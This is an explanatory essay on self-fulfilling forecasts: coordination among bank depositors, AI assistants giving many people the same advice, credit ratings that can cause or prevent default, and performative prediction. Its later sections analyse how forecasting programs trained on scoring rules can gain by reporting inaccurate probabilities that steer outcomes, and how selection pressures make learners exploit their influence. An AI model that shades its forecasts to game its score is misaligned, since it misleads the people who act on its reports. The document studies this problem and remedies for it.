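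In laboratory experiments, Camille Cornand and Frank Heinemann found that participants put more weight on a public signal than on an equally precise private one, but less than the equilibrium weight predicted by theory. People who reason only a step or two about others would behave this way, as the shopkeeper does if she stops at 62.5%. Cornand and Heinemann calculate that if people behave this way, a public signal that is more precise than private information can't make them worse off, unless the government could have acted directly instead. This supports Svensson's argument for publishing good forecasts. But a public forecast could still do harm when several outcomes are possible, because even a modest influence could move depositors across the boundary at 0.4.

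### When many people ask the same AI system

Most of a bank's depositors may ask the same AI assistant about it, but each sees only her own screen. Whether the assistant's answer works like a public forecast depends on what the depositors believe about one another. Suppose a depositor thinks that 95% of the others ask the assistant, that 90% of those are told that depositors will stay, and that 80% of those act on the answer. If the rest withdraw, the chance that another depositor will stay is about 68%, which is just too low for her to stay in the two-depositor bank. If she were sure that everyone who asked got the same answer, the chance would be 76%, and she would stay. So an assistant whose answers vary with the wording of the question coordinates people less well than a web page with one figure, even if the same number of people consult both.

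A shared assistant can affect which outcome people reach even if none of them think about the others. Suppose the average expectation in the running example decides what happens, and thousands of depositors make their own estimates of the failure rate, which centre on 0.3 with a typical error of 0.15. The individual errors cancel out, so the average is close to 0.3, and learning from later results would bring it down to 0.1. If all the depositors instead repeat one assistant's estimate, with the same typical error, its error does not cancel out, and there is about a 25% chance that everyone starts above 0.4 and ends up at 0.8.

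Copies of a language model used more similar forecasting rules than people did in Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' markets, so shared errors seem likely. But those markets, like Ashery and colleagues' naming game, used models in place of human participants. Neither experiment tested what people do after consulting a model, or whether they expect others to have consulted it.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that introducing a powerful AI system can move a society from one equilibrium to another, and that the system's timing, scale and interface may affect which one it reaches. They support this with earlier research on tipping points and with imagined cases, such as competing booking assistants that fill restaurants with reservations nobody uses. They don't measure how often shared advice has this effect. Timing,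 scale and interface do seem to be the right details to study. For example, an assistant that showed depositors how many others had received the same answer would tell them something they didn't know when the forecast came by post.

Whether people ask for advice may also matter. When Anbarcı and colleagues let one player in each pair decide whether to get recommendations, those players asked for them 78% of the time. Both players tended to follow the requested recommendations more often than those the computer had given automatically, though they had also had more practice by then.

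An assistant can give each user a different answer, as Aumann's adviser does. This could help the strawberry traders, because each needs a forecast of what the other will do. But depositors at one bank all need a forecast of the same event. If an assistant told half of them 0.1 and the other half 0.8, and their responses averaged out, the bank would fail with probability 0.45, so both forecasts would be inaccurate.

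## Credit ratings that help cause or prevent default

For more than a century, credit rating agencies have published forecasts that lenders act on. John Moody began giving letter grades to American railroad bonds in 1909. *Effects of the Introduction of Securities Ratings in the Early Twentieth Century*, by Hilt, Frydman and Bernstein, finds that his grades substantially affected bond markets. A grade summarises how likely a borrower is to default. Lenders charge more interest to borrowers with low grades, and the extra interest can itself cause a default.

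### A borrower with three accurate forecasts

A hypothetical government must raise 80 billion dollars this year to repay an old loan. Its income next year is equally likely to be any amount from 50 to 300 billion, and it will repay the new loan if it can. If it defaults, lenders recover nothing. They could earn no interest elsewhere, so they need to get back 80 billion on average. If they expect default with probability p, they ask for a repayment of 80/(1 − p) billion.

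Suppose they take p from an agency's published forecast. The true probability of default is then

f(p) = [80/(1 − p) − 50] / 250,

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

| Published forecast p | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders ask for (billions) | 80 | 100 | 133 | 200 | 229 | 400 |
| True probability f(p) | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1 |

Forecasts of 0.2 and 0.6 are accurate. So is a forecast of 1, because nobody will then lend at any price and the government can't repay its old loan. (An agency scored on accuracy might even prefer that forecast, since a certain outcome is the easiest to predict.)

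The slope of f is 0.5 at 0.2 and 2 at 0.6, so 0.6 is a threshold between the other two accurate forecasts. If an agency published 0.65 for one such government, the probability of default would be 0.71. If it then published 0.71 for the next, the probability would be 0.92, and after that, default would be certain. If the agency started at 0.55 instead, correcting its forecasts in the same way would bring them down to 0.2.

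*Servicing the Public Debt* (Calvo, 1988) showed that government debt can have several equilibria. Ayres, Navarro and colleagues (2018) explain in *Sovereign Default* that high interest rates and a high risk of default can cause each other. But they doubt that an equilibrium like the one at 0.6 would last. Lenders who ask for 200 get back 80 on average, but they would get back 90 if they all asked for 150. And if the government needed 85 instead of 80, the accurate forecast would fall from 0.6 to 0.54, as though borrowing more made default less likely.

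High interest rates are more robust when the government's income tends to be either high or low. Suppose the government will have 250 with probability 0.6 and 100 with probability 0.4. Lenders who expect no default ask for a repayment of 80, which the government can always make. Lenders who expect default with probability 0.4 ask for 133, which it can pay only when it has 250. Both forecasts are accurate, and neither is a threshold, because a small error in either doesn't change the outcome. Ayres and colleagues think long periods of economic stagnation make this pattern of income realistic.

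The number of accurate forecasts also depends on what the government sells. If it sells only a fixed promise to pay 100 next year, buyers can work out that default has a probability of 0.2, so they pay 80 and only one forecast is accurate. Governments auction fixed promises, but Ayres and colleagues point out that governments often revise the quantities and hold several auctions. A government that raised too little could borrow more, and lenders would have to forecast that too.

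### A rating that lenders expect one another to use

Boot, Milbourn and Schmeits argue in *Credit Ratings as Coordination Mechanisms* (2006) that a rating can prevent the bad outcome by serving as a focal point. In their model, the borrower is a firm that chooses how much risk to take after borrowing.

Suppose a firm borrows 80. It can choose a safe project that pays 170, or a risky one that pays 200 half the time and nothing otherwise. If lenders expect the safe project, they ask for 80 back. The firm then keeps 90 from the safe project but only 60 on average from the risky one, so it chooses the safe one, as lenders expected. If lenders expect the risky project, they ask for 160 back. The firm would then keep 10 from the safe project and 20 on average from the risky one, so it chooses the risky one, again as lenders expected.

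Now suppose that some pension funds are allowed to buy only highly rated bonds, and lend on the cheaper terms whenever the agency gives a high rating. If they supply more than a quarter of the money, the firm owes less than 140 even if everyone else charges the higher price. The firm then prefers the safe project, so the other lenders can safely offer the cheaper terms too. The agency can have this effect without private information about the firm, as long as enough investors have to follow its rating.

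The agency also needs the firm to do what it agreed to do. In an earlier version, Boot and Milbourn (2002) describe how agencies put a rating "on watch" and tell the firm what it must do to avoid a downgrade. Moody's, for example, downgraded the telephone companies KPN and France Telecom in 2000 and gave them 12 to 18 months to bring their debts into line with their new ratings.

Boot and Milbourn acknowledge a weakness in this account. Ratings are most useful when lenders disagree about a firm, but if lenders disagree too much, the rating may no longer bring them together. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy interprets the same behaviour less favourably, arguing that ratings contain little information and move markets the way sunspots do.

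### Lenient and harsh agencies

Some loan contracts include rating triggers, which are clauses that raise the interest rate or require early repayment if the borrower's credit rating falls. In a 2002 Moody's survey, 87.5% of firms said they had contracts with such clauses.

Manso (2013), in *Feedback effects of credit ratings*, studies an agency that cares only about accuracy and rates a firm with contracts like these. The firm's owners keep paying interest until income falls so low that they would rather default. If the agency is harsh and gives low ratings, the firm pays more interest and its owners default sooner, which makes the ratings accurate. A lenient agency's high ratings can also be accurate for the same firm. The lenient policy is better overall because it avoids the cost of unnecessary bankruptcies. In the main numerical example in Manso's 2011 draft, these costs are about 10%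 of the value of the firm's assets under the harsh policy and almost nothing under the lenient one. That example assumes income tends to return to a normal level. If each percentage change in income is instead permanent and unpredictable, which is another standard assumption, only one policy is accurate.

After the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, Standard & Poor's explained why it usually ignored triggers when setting ratings: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense." But an agency that ignores triggers gives the same rating to firms with different chances of default. Moody's announced in 2002 that it would test whether firms could survive if their triggers went off. Manso objects that a firm can fail this test and still deserve a high rating, because the test assumes the downgrade whose accuracy is in question. He suggests that each firm pay its rating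 agency a small fee for as long as the firm survives, which would lead the agency to prefer a lenient policy whenever lenient and harsh policies would both be accurate.

Small changes can also leave no lenient forecast that is accurate. In the debt example, lenders cannot get back more than 90 on average, whatever repayment they ask for. If the government needs to borrow 89, a default forecast of about 0.34 is accurate. If it needs 91, the only accurate forecast is certain default. An agency that had made no mistakes would have to cut its rating from moderate to the lowest after debt rose by about 2%, and critics might accuse it of having reacted too late.

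Competition between agencies can select either policy, depending on how lenders use the ratings. Suppose two agencies rate the government in the debt example, each wants to be more accurate than the other, and lenders go by the worse rating. If both forecast a default probability of 0.2, one can beat the other by switching to 0.6, because lenders then ask for 200 and the default probability becomes 0.6. If both forecast 0.6, one can beat the other in the same way by forecasting certain default, so both end up forecasting certain default. If lenders go by the better rating, an agency can beat its rival by switching from a higher forecast to 0.2, so both end up at 0.2.

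Manso cites a sample of 50 loan contracts with triggers, of which 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average. He also notes that patient agencies might avoid the contest, since each could hold back for as long as the other did.

### When ratings make a crisis worse

*Credit Rating and Debt Crises* (Holden, Natvik and Vigier, 2018) examines when a rating agency that wants to be right makes default more likely. In the model, many lenders have made short-term loans to a government, and each decides whether to renew. The government defaults if its reserves can't cover the loans that lenders refuse to renew. Each lender has a private estimate of the reserves, as in a global game, and the agency announces only "good" or "bad".

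Whether good or bad ratings have the larger effect depends on how badly lenders need cash. Suppose money is tight, and lenders renew their loans only if they think repayment is at least 80% likely. Without a rating agency, the government then defaults if its reserves are below 80% of its short-term debt. Lenders who are still willing to renew have seen encouraging private estimates. A good rating adds little to what they already believe, while a bad rating contradicts their estimates and may change their minds. When money is plentiful, even lenders with discouraging estimates renew, and good ratings have the larger effect.

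An agency that wants to be right prefers the rating that does more to make itself come true. It therefore gives more bad ratings when money is tight and more good ratings when money is plentiful. Ratings increase the risk of default when that risk is already high and reduce it when it is low. Suppose, for example, that the agency and each lender can misjudge the reserves by up to three times the debt. The formulas in the 2016 manuscript *Equilibrium Rating and Debt Crises* then imply that a bad rating raises the reserves needed to avoid default from 80% to about 88%, while a good rating leaves them at 80%. The agency gives a bad rating if its estimate of the reserves is below about 84%, although an observer with the same information and no influence would predict default only below 80%.

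The model's condition for a single equilibrium requires private errors so large that they are hard to believe. With lenders who insist on an 80% chance of repayment, those errors can exceed twice the whole debt. If the agency knows the reserves exactly, the original selection problem returns, because the agency can draw the line between good and bad anywhere between 0% and 100% and its rating will always come true. The result about crises therefore applies best to agencies that have some influence but cannot decide the outcome alone.

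### Enron and AIG

Several of Enron's financial arrangements depended on its credit rating. Some of its partnerships had to repay their debts early if Enron's share price fell far enough and it lost its investment-grade rating (a rating high enough for many institutions' requirements). A planned merger with a rival, Dynegy, also depended on Enron keeping that rating. Losing it would therefore have taken away money Enron was counting on, whatever the agencies thought of its accounts.

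The insurance company AIG is a larger example. It had sold insurance against losses on mortgage-related bonds and had promised buyers to set aside more cash as security if its own rating fell. In August 2008 it warned that a downgrade could force it to post more than 13 billion dollars and could lead to another 4.6 billion in early payments, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Naked Capitalism (2008). On 15 September, S&P cut one of its ratings on AIG from AA− to A−. Moody's lowered its rating from Aa3 to A2, as ThinkAdvisor reported in *What AIG Said About Ratings In Its Last 10-Q* (2008). AIG then had to find another 14.5 billion dollars in security, according to ProPublica. On 16 September, the Federal Reserve pledged 85 billion to save it.

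On one reading, the rating agencies caused an already weak AIG to fail by downgrading it. S&P's explanation for its downgrade partly supports this, because S&P mentioned AIG's reduced ability to meet collateral demands, and the downgrade immediately created more of them. AIG's advisers and regulators could see the danger beforehand. An assessment quoted by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) listed the downgrade triggers among six concerns about the company.

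But AIG was also losing money on a scale that no rating could have caused. McDonald and Paulson (2015), in *AIG in Hindsight*, estimate that it eventually lost more than 30 billion dollars on the insurance and at least another 21 billion on a separate business, in which it lent out bonds for cash and invested much of the cash in mortgages. The borrowers could ask for their cash back at short notice, and AIG had to pay out 5.2 billion on 15 September alone. Many of its mortgage investments never paid off, although its executives had claimed that they eventually would. McDonald and Paulson conclude that AIG was short of cash and that its solvency was also in real doubt. The downgrades probably had more effect on when AIG ran out of money than on whether it was in trouble.

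### Separating a rating from the news behind it

Agencies usually downgrade a borrower after bad news, so a fall in the price of its bonds could be a reaction to the news. Some researchers have looked for changes in ratings that involved no news. Manso reviews several:

- In April 1982, Moody's divided its broad grades into finer ones, so that an A-rated firm became A1, A2 or A3. Doron Kliger and Oded Sarig found that bond yields moved in the direction of the new labels.
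- When American regulators began to recognise ratings from a smaller agency, Dominion, yields fell for firms that Dominion rated more highly than other agencies did. Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan attribute this to the official status of the ratings, which investors could already see.
- In 2005, a change in the rules of the Lehman Brothers bond indexes moved some bonds from high yield to investment grade. These bonds then earned unusually high returns.

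These studies provide good evidence that ratings affect what borrowers pay, but they don't show that the extra cost often causes default. Kliger and Sarig found no significant effect on the total value of the firms, because the values of their shares and bonds moved in opposite directions. Boot and Milbourn think this fits their theory, in which a rating mainly affects how much risk a firm takes. It also fits a simpler account in which investors learned something about risk from Moody's new labels and the firms carried on as before.

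Investors also tend to react more to downgrades than to upgrades. Boot and Milbourn's explanation is that a downgrade reveals that a firm has failed to keep its promises to the agency. Holden and colleagues would expect the difference to depend on how tight money is. Another possibility is that firms announce good news themselves, so investors learn little from an upgrade.

The evidence about governments is harder to interpret. In May 2010, Angela Merkel and Nicolas Sarkozy complained in a joint letter that an agency had downgraded Greece before anyone knew the size of its rescue package, and questioned the agencies' role in spreading crises. Politicians had an obvious motive to blame someone else. Still, expectations seem to have mattered in the euro area. *Self Fulfilling Debt Crises with Long Stagnations* reports that the extra interest Italy and Spain paid rose from almost nothing in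 early 2009 to more than 5 percentage points by the summer of 2012. It fell substantially after Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. The two countries' debts hadn't shrunk, but lenders now had a reason to expect help. This supports Calvo's theory better than the complaint about agencies, because lenders could have become pessimistic without a downgrade.

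One way a government's credit rating affects the wider economy is through bank regulation. Under the international Basel II rules, the capital banks need depends on ratings and rises in uneven steps as ratings fall, so some government downgrades tighten the requirements much more than others. *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* uses these steps to study how such downgrades affect borrowers.

Agencies are also reluctant to downgrade borrowers with rating triggers, according to a study by Pepa Kraft that Manso cites. If so, they sometimes prevent defaults of the kind critics accuse them of causing, but a rating kept high for this reason may mislead new lenders.

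### Weakening the link

Regulators gave ratings some of their influence. Starting in 1936, American rules barred certain institutions from holding low-rated bonds, and later rules extended similar limits to savings banks and money market funds. After the financial crisis, the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 required federal regulators to remove references to ratings from their rules. In Europe, a 2013 regulation required agencies to announce in advance the dates they would publish ratings of governments, and to publish them while markets were closed.

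Kisgen and Strahan's result suggests that removing a rating's official status should reduce its effect on interest rates. But pension funds can keep their own guidelines, and lenders can keep writing triggers into private contracts. It is also hard to tell whether the reforms have prevented defaults, because in the same years banks had to hold more capital and central banks became more willing to lend.

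Requiring agencies to give better ratings in a crisis would probably fail because, as Holden and colleagues point out, investors would know about the requirement and discount the ratings.

Other measures change how the outcome responds to a forecast. Calvo suggested a ceiling on interest rates. If lenders in the debt example could ask for no more than 120, the default probability could be at most 0.28 once the government had its loan, so a forecast of 0.6 would no longer be accurate. But lenders who believed a published forecast above 1/3 would want more than 120, so they would refuse to lend, and the government would certainly default.

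A central bank could avoid this by offering to lend the 80 in return for 100 whenever private lenders asked for more. The government would then default with probability 0.2 at most, and every forecast above that would be too high. The central bank would break even on average, and if lenders believed the offer, the bank would never have to lend. The fall in Italian and Spanish interest rates after Draghi's promise is the best evidence that such an offer can work. But if the bank misjudges the government's income, it may lend to a borrower that can't repay on any terms.

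Borrowers can also protect themselves by borrowing for longer. Suppose the government in the example has already fixed the terms on three quarters of its debt. It owes 75 on that part next year and has to raise only 20 now. A forecast of 0.2 is still accurate, but the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.9. If an agency wrongly published 0.65, the true probability of default would be about 0.33, and correcting the forecast would bring the probability back to 0.2.

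## Which forecast a score for accuracy rewards

A rating agency has to consider its fees and reputation as well as accuracy, but developers can train a forecasting program on accuracy alone, with a formula that scores each forecast against its outcome. They usually choose a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest probabilities.

The quadratic score is 1 minus the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. Suppose a forecaster thinks a bank has a 0.3 chance of failing and reports r. The expected score is

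1 − 0.3(1 − r)² − 0.7r² = 0.79 − (r − 0.3)²,

which is highest when r is 0.3. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 0.3 scores −1.20 if the bank fails and −0.36 if it survives, and a forecast of 0 scores minus infinity if the bank fails. As Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out, developers use this score, with its sign reversed, to train large language models.

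Both scores are strictly proper, meaning that any dishonest report lowers the expected score, as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to John McCarthy in 1956.

### When the forecast moves the outcome

In the running example, a forecast of p makes the true probability f(p), so the forecaster's expected score depends on both.

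| Published forecast | True probability | Quadratic score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 0.968 | minus infinity |
| 0.01 | 0.038 | 0.963 | −0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.91 | −0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.76 | −0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.84 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.892 | 0.892 | minus infinity |

Of the three accurate forecasts, 0.1 scores best under both rules. But under each rule, an inaccurate forecast scores best overall. The quadratic score is best for a forecast of 0, after which 3.2% of the banks fail, and the logarithmic score is best for a forecast of about 0.01, after which about 3.8% fail.

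To see why, let q be the true probability. The expected squared error is then

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part is the forecaster's own error. The second part measures how unpredictable the outcome is even to someone who knows q, and it is largest when q is 0.5. A forecaster who can't influence the bank can reduce only the first part. One who can influence it may do better by accepting a small error to make the outcome more predictable. Moving the forecast from 0.1 to 0 adds 0.001 to the first part and reduces the second by 0.059.

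### Extreme forecasts score better

Under any strictly proper score, 0.4 scores lower than at least one of the other two accurate forecasts, 0.1 and 0.8. Imagine 700 banks that no forecast can influence. Of these, 400 each have a 0.1 chance of failing and 300 each have a 0.8 chance, so about 280 will fail, or 40%. A forecaster who knows each bank's chance and reports it must score higher on average than one who says 0.4 for every bank. The second forecaster's average is the same as the score 0.4 gets when it is accurate, so 0.1 or 0.8, or both, must score higher than that when accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any number of outcomes, an accurate forecast that is a weighted average of other accurate forecasts never scores best.

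The choice between 0.1 and 0.8 depends on the score. The quadratic and logarithmic scores are symmetric, meaning they treat failure and survival alike, so an accurate forecast of 0.2 earns as much as an accurate forecast of 0.8. Under these scores, an accurate forecast earns least at 0.5 and more the closer it is to 0 or 1, so 0.1 ranks first, 0.8 second and 0.4 last.

The quadratic score ranks an accurate forecast of 0.1 above an accurate forecast of 0.8, but an asymmetric score can reverse that order. Suppose the developers subtract one point from the quadratic score whenever a bank survives. The deduction doesn't depend on the forecast, so the score is still strictly proper, and a weather forecaster, whose forecasts don't affect the weather, would have no reason to change them. But an accurate forecast of p now has an expected score of p², which is 0.01 for 0.1 and 0.64 for 0.8. The highest-scoring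 forecast is now 1, even though only 89.2% of the banks fail after it.

A symmetric score can also reward a forecast that makes a bank run likely. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a similar bank, for which the accurate forecasts of a run are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under a symmetric score, 0.1 and 0.9 earn the same. With their reaction function, a forecast of 1 earns the highest quadratic score and makes the probability of a run 0.946.

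### Why the best forecast is usually inaccurate

Let G(p) be what an accurate forecast of p earns on average, and let g(p) be the slope of G. For two outcomes, any smooth proper score has the expected value

G(p) + g(p)(q − p).

For the quadratic score, G(p) is 1 − p + p² and g(p) is 2p − 1. If q is f(p), the expected score changes with the forecast at the rate

g′(p)[f(p) − p] + f′(p)g(p).

The first term favors accuracy, and the second favors forecasts that lead to higher-scoring outcomes. At a fixed point the first term is zero, so the forecaster can gain by moving away unless f is flat there or g is zero. For a symmetric score, g is zero only at 0.5. At 0.1, f′ is 0.79 and g is −0.8, so the expected score changes at a rate of about −0.63. Lowering the forecast from 0.10 to 0.09 raises the expected score by about 0.006 in all, while the error it introduces subtracts only 0.000005.

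Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a smooth reaction function picked at random from a broad class, the chance that an accurate forecast strictly between 0 and 1 scores best is zero. An accurate forecast of exactly 0 or 1 can still score best, as the forecast of certain default does in the debt example.

The problem also arises when only one forecast is accurate. Suppose a bank's true probability of failure is 0.125 + 0.25p, where p is the forecast probability. The accurate forecast is 1/6 (about 0.167). The expected quadratic score is 0.875 − 0.5p², so the highest-scoring forecast is 0, after which 12.5% of such banks fail. Under the logarithmic score, the highest-scoring forecast is about 0.10, after which 15% fail.

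These errors have limits. At the best forecast between 0 and 1, the two pulls cancel, which gives

p − f(p) = f′(p)g(p)/g′(p).

For the quadratic score, g(p)/g′(p) is p − 0.5, which is at most 0.5 in size. So if raising the forecast by one point never moves the true probability by more than L points, the best forecast is wrong by at most L/2. For the logarithmic score, the limit is about 0.22L. If L is below 1, dividing either limit by 1 − L gives the maximum distance between the best forecast and the fixed point. The bank in the last paragraph has an L of 0.25, and the error of its quadratic forecast equals the limit of 0.125. When L is close to 1, the best forecast can be almost accurate and still be at the opposite end of the scale from the only fixed point.

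Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations. With two outcomes and straight-line reaction functions, the largest errors matched the limits for slopes up to 0.5. The errors were smaller for steeper slopes, because almost any forecast is nearly accurate when the slope is near 1. With five outcomes and 948 random reaction functions, the average distance between the best quadratic forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, about the same as overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. Because the reaction functions were random, this average doesn't indicate how much a real forecaster would gain by misreporting.

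### Changing the score

With two outcomes, developers can keep the best-scoring forecast close to accurate by using a score in which g(p) is e^(Kp) for a large K. Then g(p)/g′(p) is 1/K, and the error is at most L/K. In the running example L is about 1.12, so K must be about 112 to keep the error within one point. The best-scoring forecast is then about 0.82, after which 81.4% of the banks fail. This forecast is almost accurate, but it is near the worst of the three accurate forecasts for depositors. The score is also impractical, because a one-point error near 0.8 is penalized about 10^34 times as heavily as one near 0.1. Every score that guarantees such small errors has penalties that vary enormously, and with three or more outcomes no proper score can make the errors arbitrarily small for a given L.

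Boeken and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring only the forecaster's own error, (p − q)². Nobody observes q, but it is possible to estimate this error without bias if at least two outcomes follow the same forecast. If a share s of n banks fails, the penalty is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

If the forecast is 0.1 for each of two banks, the penalty is 0.01 if neither fails, −0.09 if one does and 0.81 if both do. When the true probability is 0.1, the average penalty is zero. In the running example, the forecasts 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 all have an average penalty of zero, while a forecast of 0 has an average penalty of 0.001. The forecaster therefore has a reason to be accurate but no reason to prefer one accurate forecast to another. This score suits an agency that rates many similar banks, but not one that forecasts a single election.

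Another approach is to ask for forecasts that depend on how people respond, such as the chance of failure if a tenth of depositors withdraw. If the forecast affects the bank only through withdrawals, each of these questions has one accurate answer. But ordinary proper scores can reward false answers. Suppose one treatment works half the time and another a quarter of the time, and a doctor chooses whichever has the better forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster instead claims that the first treatment works only 20% of the time, the doctor chooses the second, whose results are easier to predict. Nobody discovers the false claim because the first treatment isn't tried, and the forecaster's expected error falls to 0.19.

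### Counting one's influence or taking the outcome as given

All of these incentives apply to a forecaster who considers how the forecast will affect the outcome when choosing it. A forecast is performatively optimal if it has the highest expected score once that effect is included. It is performatively stable if no other forecast would have scored better against the outcomes that this one produced. Perdomo and colleagues introduced both terms in 2020.

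Of the two kinds, only a performatively stable forecast has to be a fixed point. Suppose a forecaster announces p and takes the resulting probability, f(p), as given. Under a strictly proper score, the best report is then f(p), so p is the best report exactly when p equals f(p). Every fixed point is therefore performatively stable.

A forecast of 0 is performatively optimal under the quadratic score but not performatively stable. If 0 is forecast, 3.2% of the banks then fail, and a forecaster who takes that rate as given would rather have said 0.032. That forecast isn't stable either, because it would raise the rate to 0.051. A forecast of 0.8 is stable, since the same forecaster would have no reason to change it, even though 0.1 would score better. Performative stability doesn't depend on what happens after a small error, so 0.4 is also stable even though repeated correction moves away from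 it.

### Which kind training produces

A program that adjusts itself to fit each observed result better does not account for its forecast's effect on that result. Under the quadratic score, its average adjustment is proportional to f(p) − p, like the partial corrections described earlier, so it is zero at every fixed point. If the developers instead have the program try different forecasts and reinforce those that score well, its adjustments do account for that effect. At 0.1 the average adjustment is then downward, at the rate of −0.63 calculated above. Oesterheld and colleagues place policy-gradient methods, a common form of reinforcement learning, in this second group, along with Q-learning, which estimates the score of each possible forecast and picks the forecast with the highest estimate.

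Choosing between programs can have the same effect. Suppose a company runs two programs on separate sets of banks like the one in the running example. One announces 0.1 and gets an average score of 0.91, while the other announces 0 and gets an average of 0.968. If the company keeps the program with the higher score, it selects for influence even if it trained neither program to use its influence.

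*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with simple learners. In one test, a learner had to guess two random numbers that each averaged zero. If it guessed more than 0.5 for the second number, the first became perfectly predictable in the next round. Learners trained in the ordinary way almost never exploited this, but many did when the researchers trained a large population together and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best.

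In another test, cooperating immediately lowered the learner's score by half a point and raised it by a full point in the next round. The researchers set the learner to maximize only its reward in the current round, so it should never have cooperated. But with Q-learning and no selection among learners, it cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. These learners mostly repeated their last action, so they were usually cooperating again when the reward for earlier cooperation arrived, and they wrongly attributed that reward to their current action.

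These experiments are indirect evidence about banks, because the learners influenced later rounds, not the outcome they were forecasting. But they show that a developer can change whether a program exploits its influence without changing the score. Krueger and colleagues also moved learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's efforts benefited another. This nearly eliminated this exploitation in most versions of the simple tests. It didn't work in a simulated news service, where selection made the recommendations more accurate but also made readers' interests drift faster.

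Many forecasting programs learn from historical records, which their own forecasts did not affect. Rubi and Johannes explain in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that such records can't distinguish a program that maximises its score from one that reports what it believes. Both do equally well in training and differ only after release, when forecasts of 80% and 30% might both be accurate. The score-maximising program would choose 80%, while the other would have no preference. Rubi and Johannes think training may favour the program that reports what it believes because it is simpler. Both programs estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximising one also has to calculate which forecast to report.

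This argument is reasonable but incomplete. When the true probability depends on the forecast, a program that reports its belief also needs a further calculation to find a forecast that will still be accurate once published. The simplest program might skip that step and report the chance of failure as if nobody would read the forecast.

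## What a trained predictor inherits from its data and starting guess

Suppose developers train a program on records from before anyone published forecasts, when 35% of banks like the one in the running example failed. The program forecasts a 35% chance of failure. That would be accurate if nobody read the forecast, but depositors read it and 34.4% of the banks fail. The developers then retrain the program on the new results, so from then on its own forecasts influence the data it learns from.

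### Repeated retraining

Perdomo and colleagues analysed this loop in 2020:

1. Fit the program to the data available.
2. Publish its forecasts.
3. Observe the outcomes, which the forecasts have influenced.
4. Refit the program to those outcomes alone, and return to step 2.

If the program reports a single number and its training minimises squared error, the best fit is the latest failure rate. Retraining is then the same as repeated correction, so the basin in which the program starts determines which forecast it settles on.

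| Rounds of retraining | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast if 35% failed before publication | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Forecast if 45% failed before publication | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Both programs end up looking accurate, like the two agencies, one of which started after a calm decade and the other after a crisis. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never contradict it.

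Perdomo and colleagues' convergence theorem applies only when forecasts weakly influence the outcome. For a single number and squared error, this means the slope of f must stay below 1 in absolute value. If depositors reacted half as strongly, each round would multiply a forecast's distance from the only fixed point by at most 0.56. After ten rounds, the ten-point difference between the two programs would shrink to less than a twentieth of a point, so the old records would have almost no effect on the forecast.

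With the depositors' actual reactions, the slope reaches 1.12, so the theorem doesn't apply. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that there can be more than one stable model. Retraining still settles here because f rises smoothly, but the records determine which stable model it reaches.

With other reaction functions, retraining may never settle. Suppose a government rescues every bank with a forecast above 0.5, and all the others fail. If a program forecasts 1, no banks fail, so retraining switches the forecast to 0. Then every bank fails, retraining switches the forecast back to 1, and the cycle repeats forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) discusses an example with the same pattern. It also cites a recent proof that finding a single stable model is "PPAD-hard" when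 influence is strong, so probably no fast method works in every case. That difficulty concerns models with many adjustable numbers, whereas anyone who knew f could find the bank's three fixed points with a calculator.

### What decides the starting side

Anything that moves the first published forecast across 0.4, such as a different choice of records, changes where retraining leads. Suppose 20% of banks failed in calm years and 60% in crisis years, and four of the ten years on record were crisis years. The average failure rate is 0.36, and retraining from there leads to a forecast of 0.1. If the developers discard the three oldest years as out of date, and those years were calm, the average rises to 0.43 and retraining leads to 0.8.

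With few records, the program's prior also matters. Suppose 7 of 20 banks failed, a rate of 0.35, but the program starts with a prior estimate of 0.5 and gives it as much weight as another 20 banks. Its first forecast is then 17/40, or 0.425, and retraining leads to 0.8. With 1,000 records and the same failure rate, the prior would barely change the forecast. A neural network's initial weights can have a similar effect. Before training, a network with one yes-or-no output often gives a probability near 0.5, so if it learned only from live results, it would start in the range where retraining leads to 0.8.

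If a program learns from one record at a time, its forecast also depends on the order of the records and the size of its updates. Suppose its forecast of survival starts at 0.35 and moves a tenth of the way toward each result. If it reads 13 survivals and then 7 failures, it ends at 0.40. With the failures first, it ends at 0.79. Smaller updates or repeated passes through shuffled records would make the order matter less.

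Finally, the records are noisy. If the true rate before publication was 0.35, there is about a 19% chance that more than 20 of 50 banks failed, in which case the program would start above 0.4 even though the true rate was below it. With 1,000 banks, the chance of an observed rate above 0.4 is less than one in a thousand.

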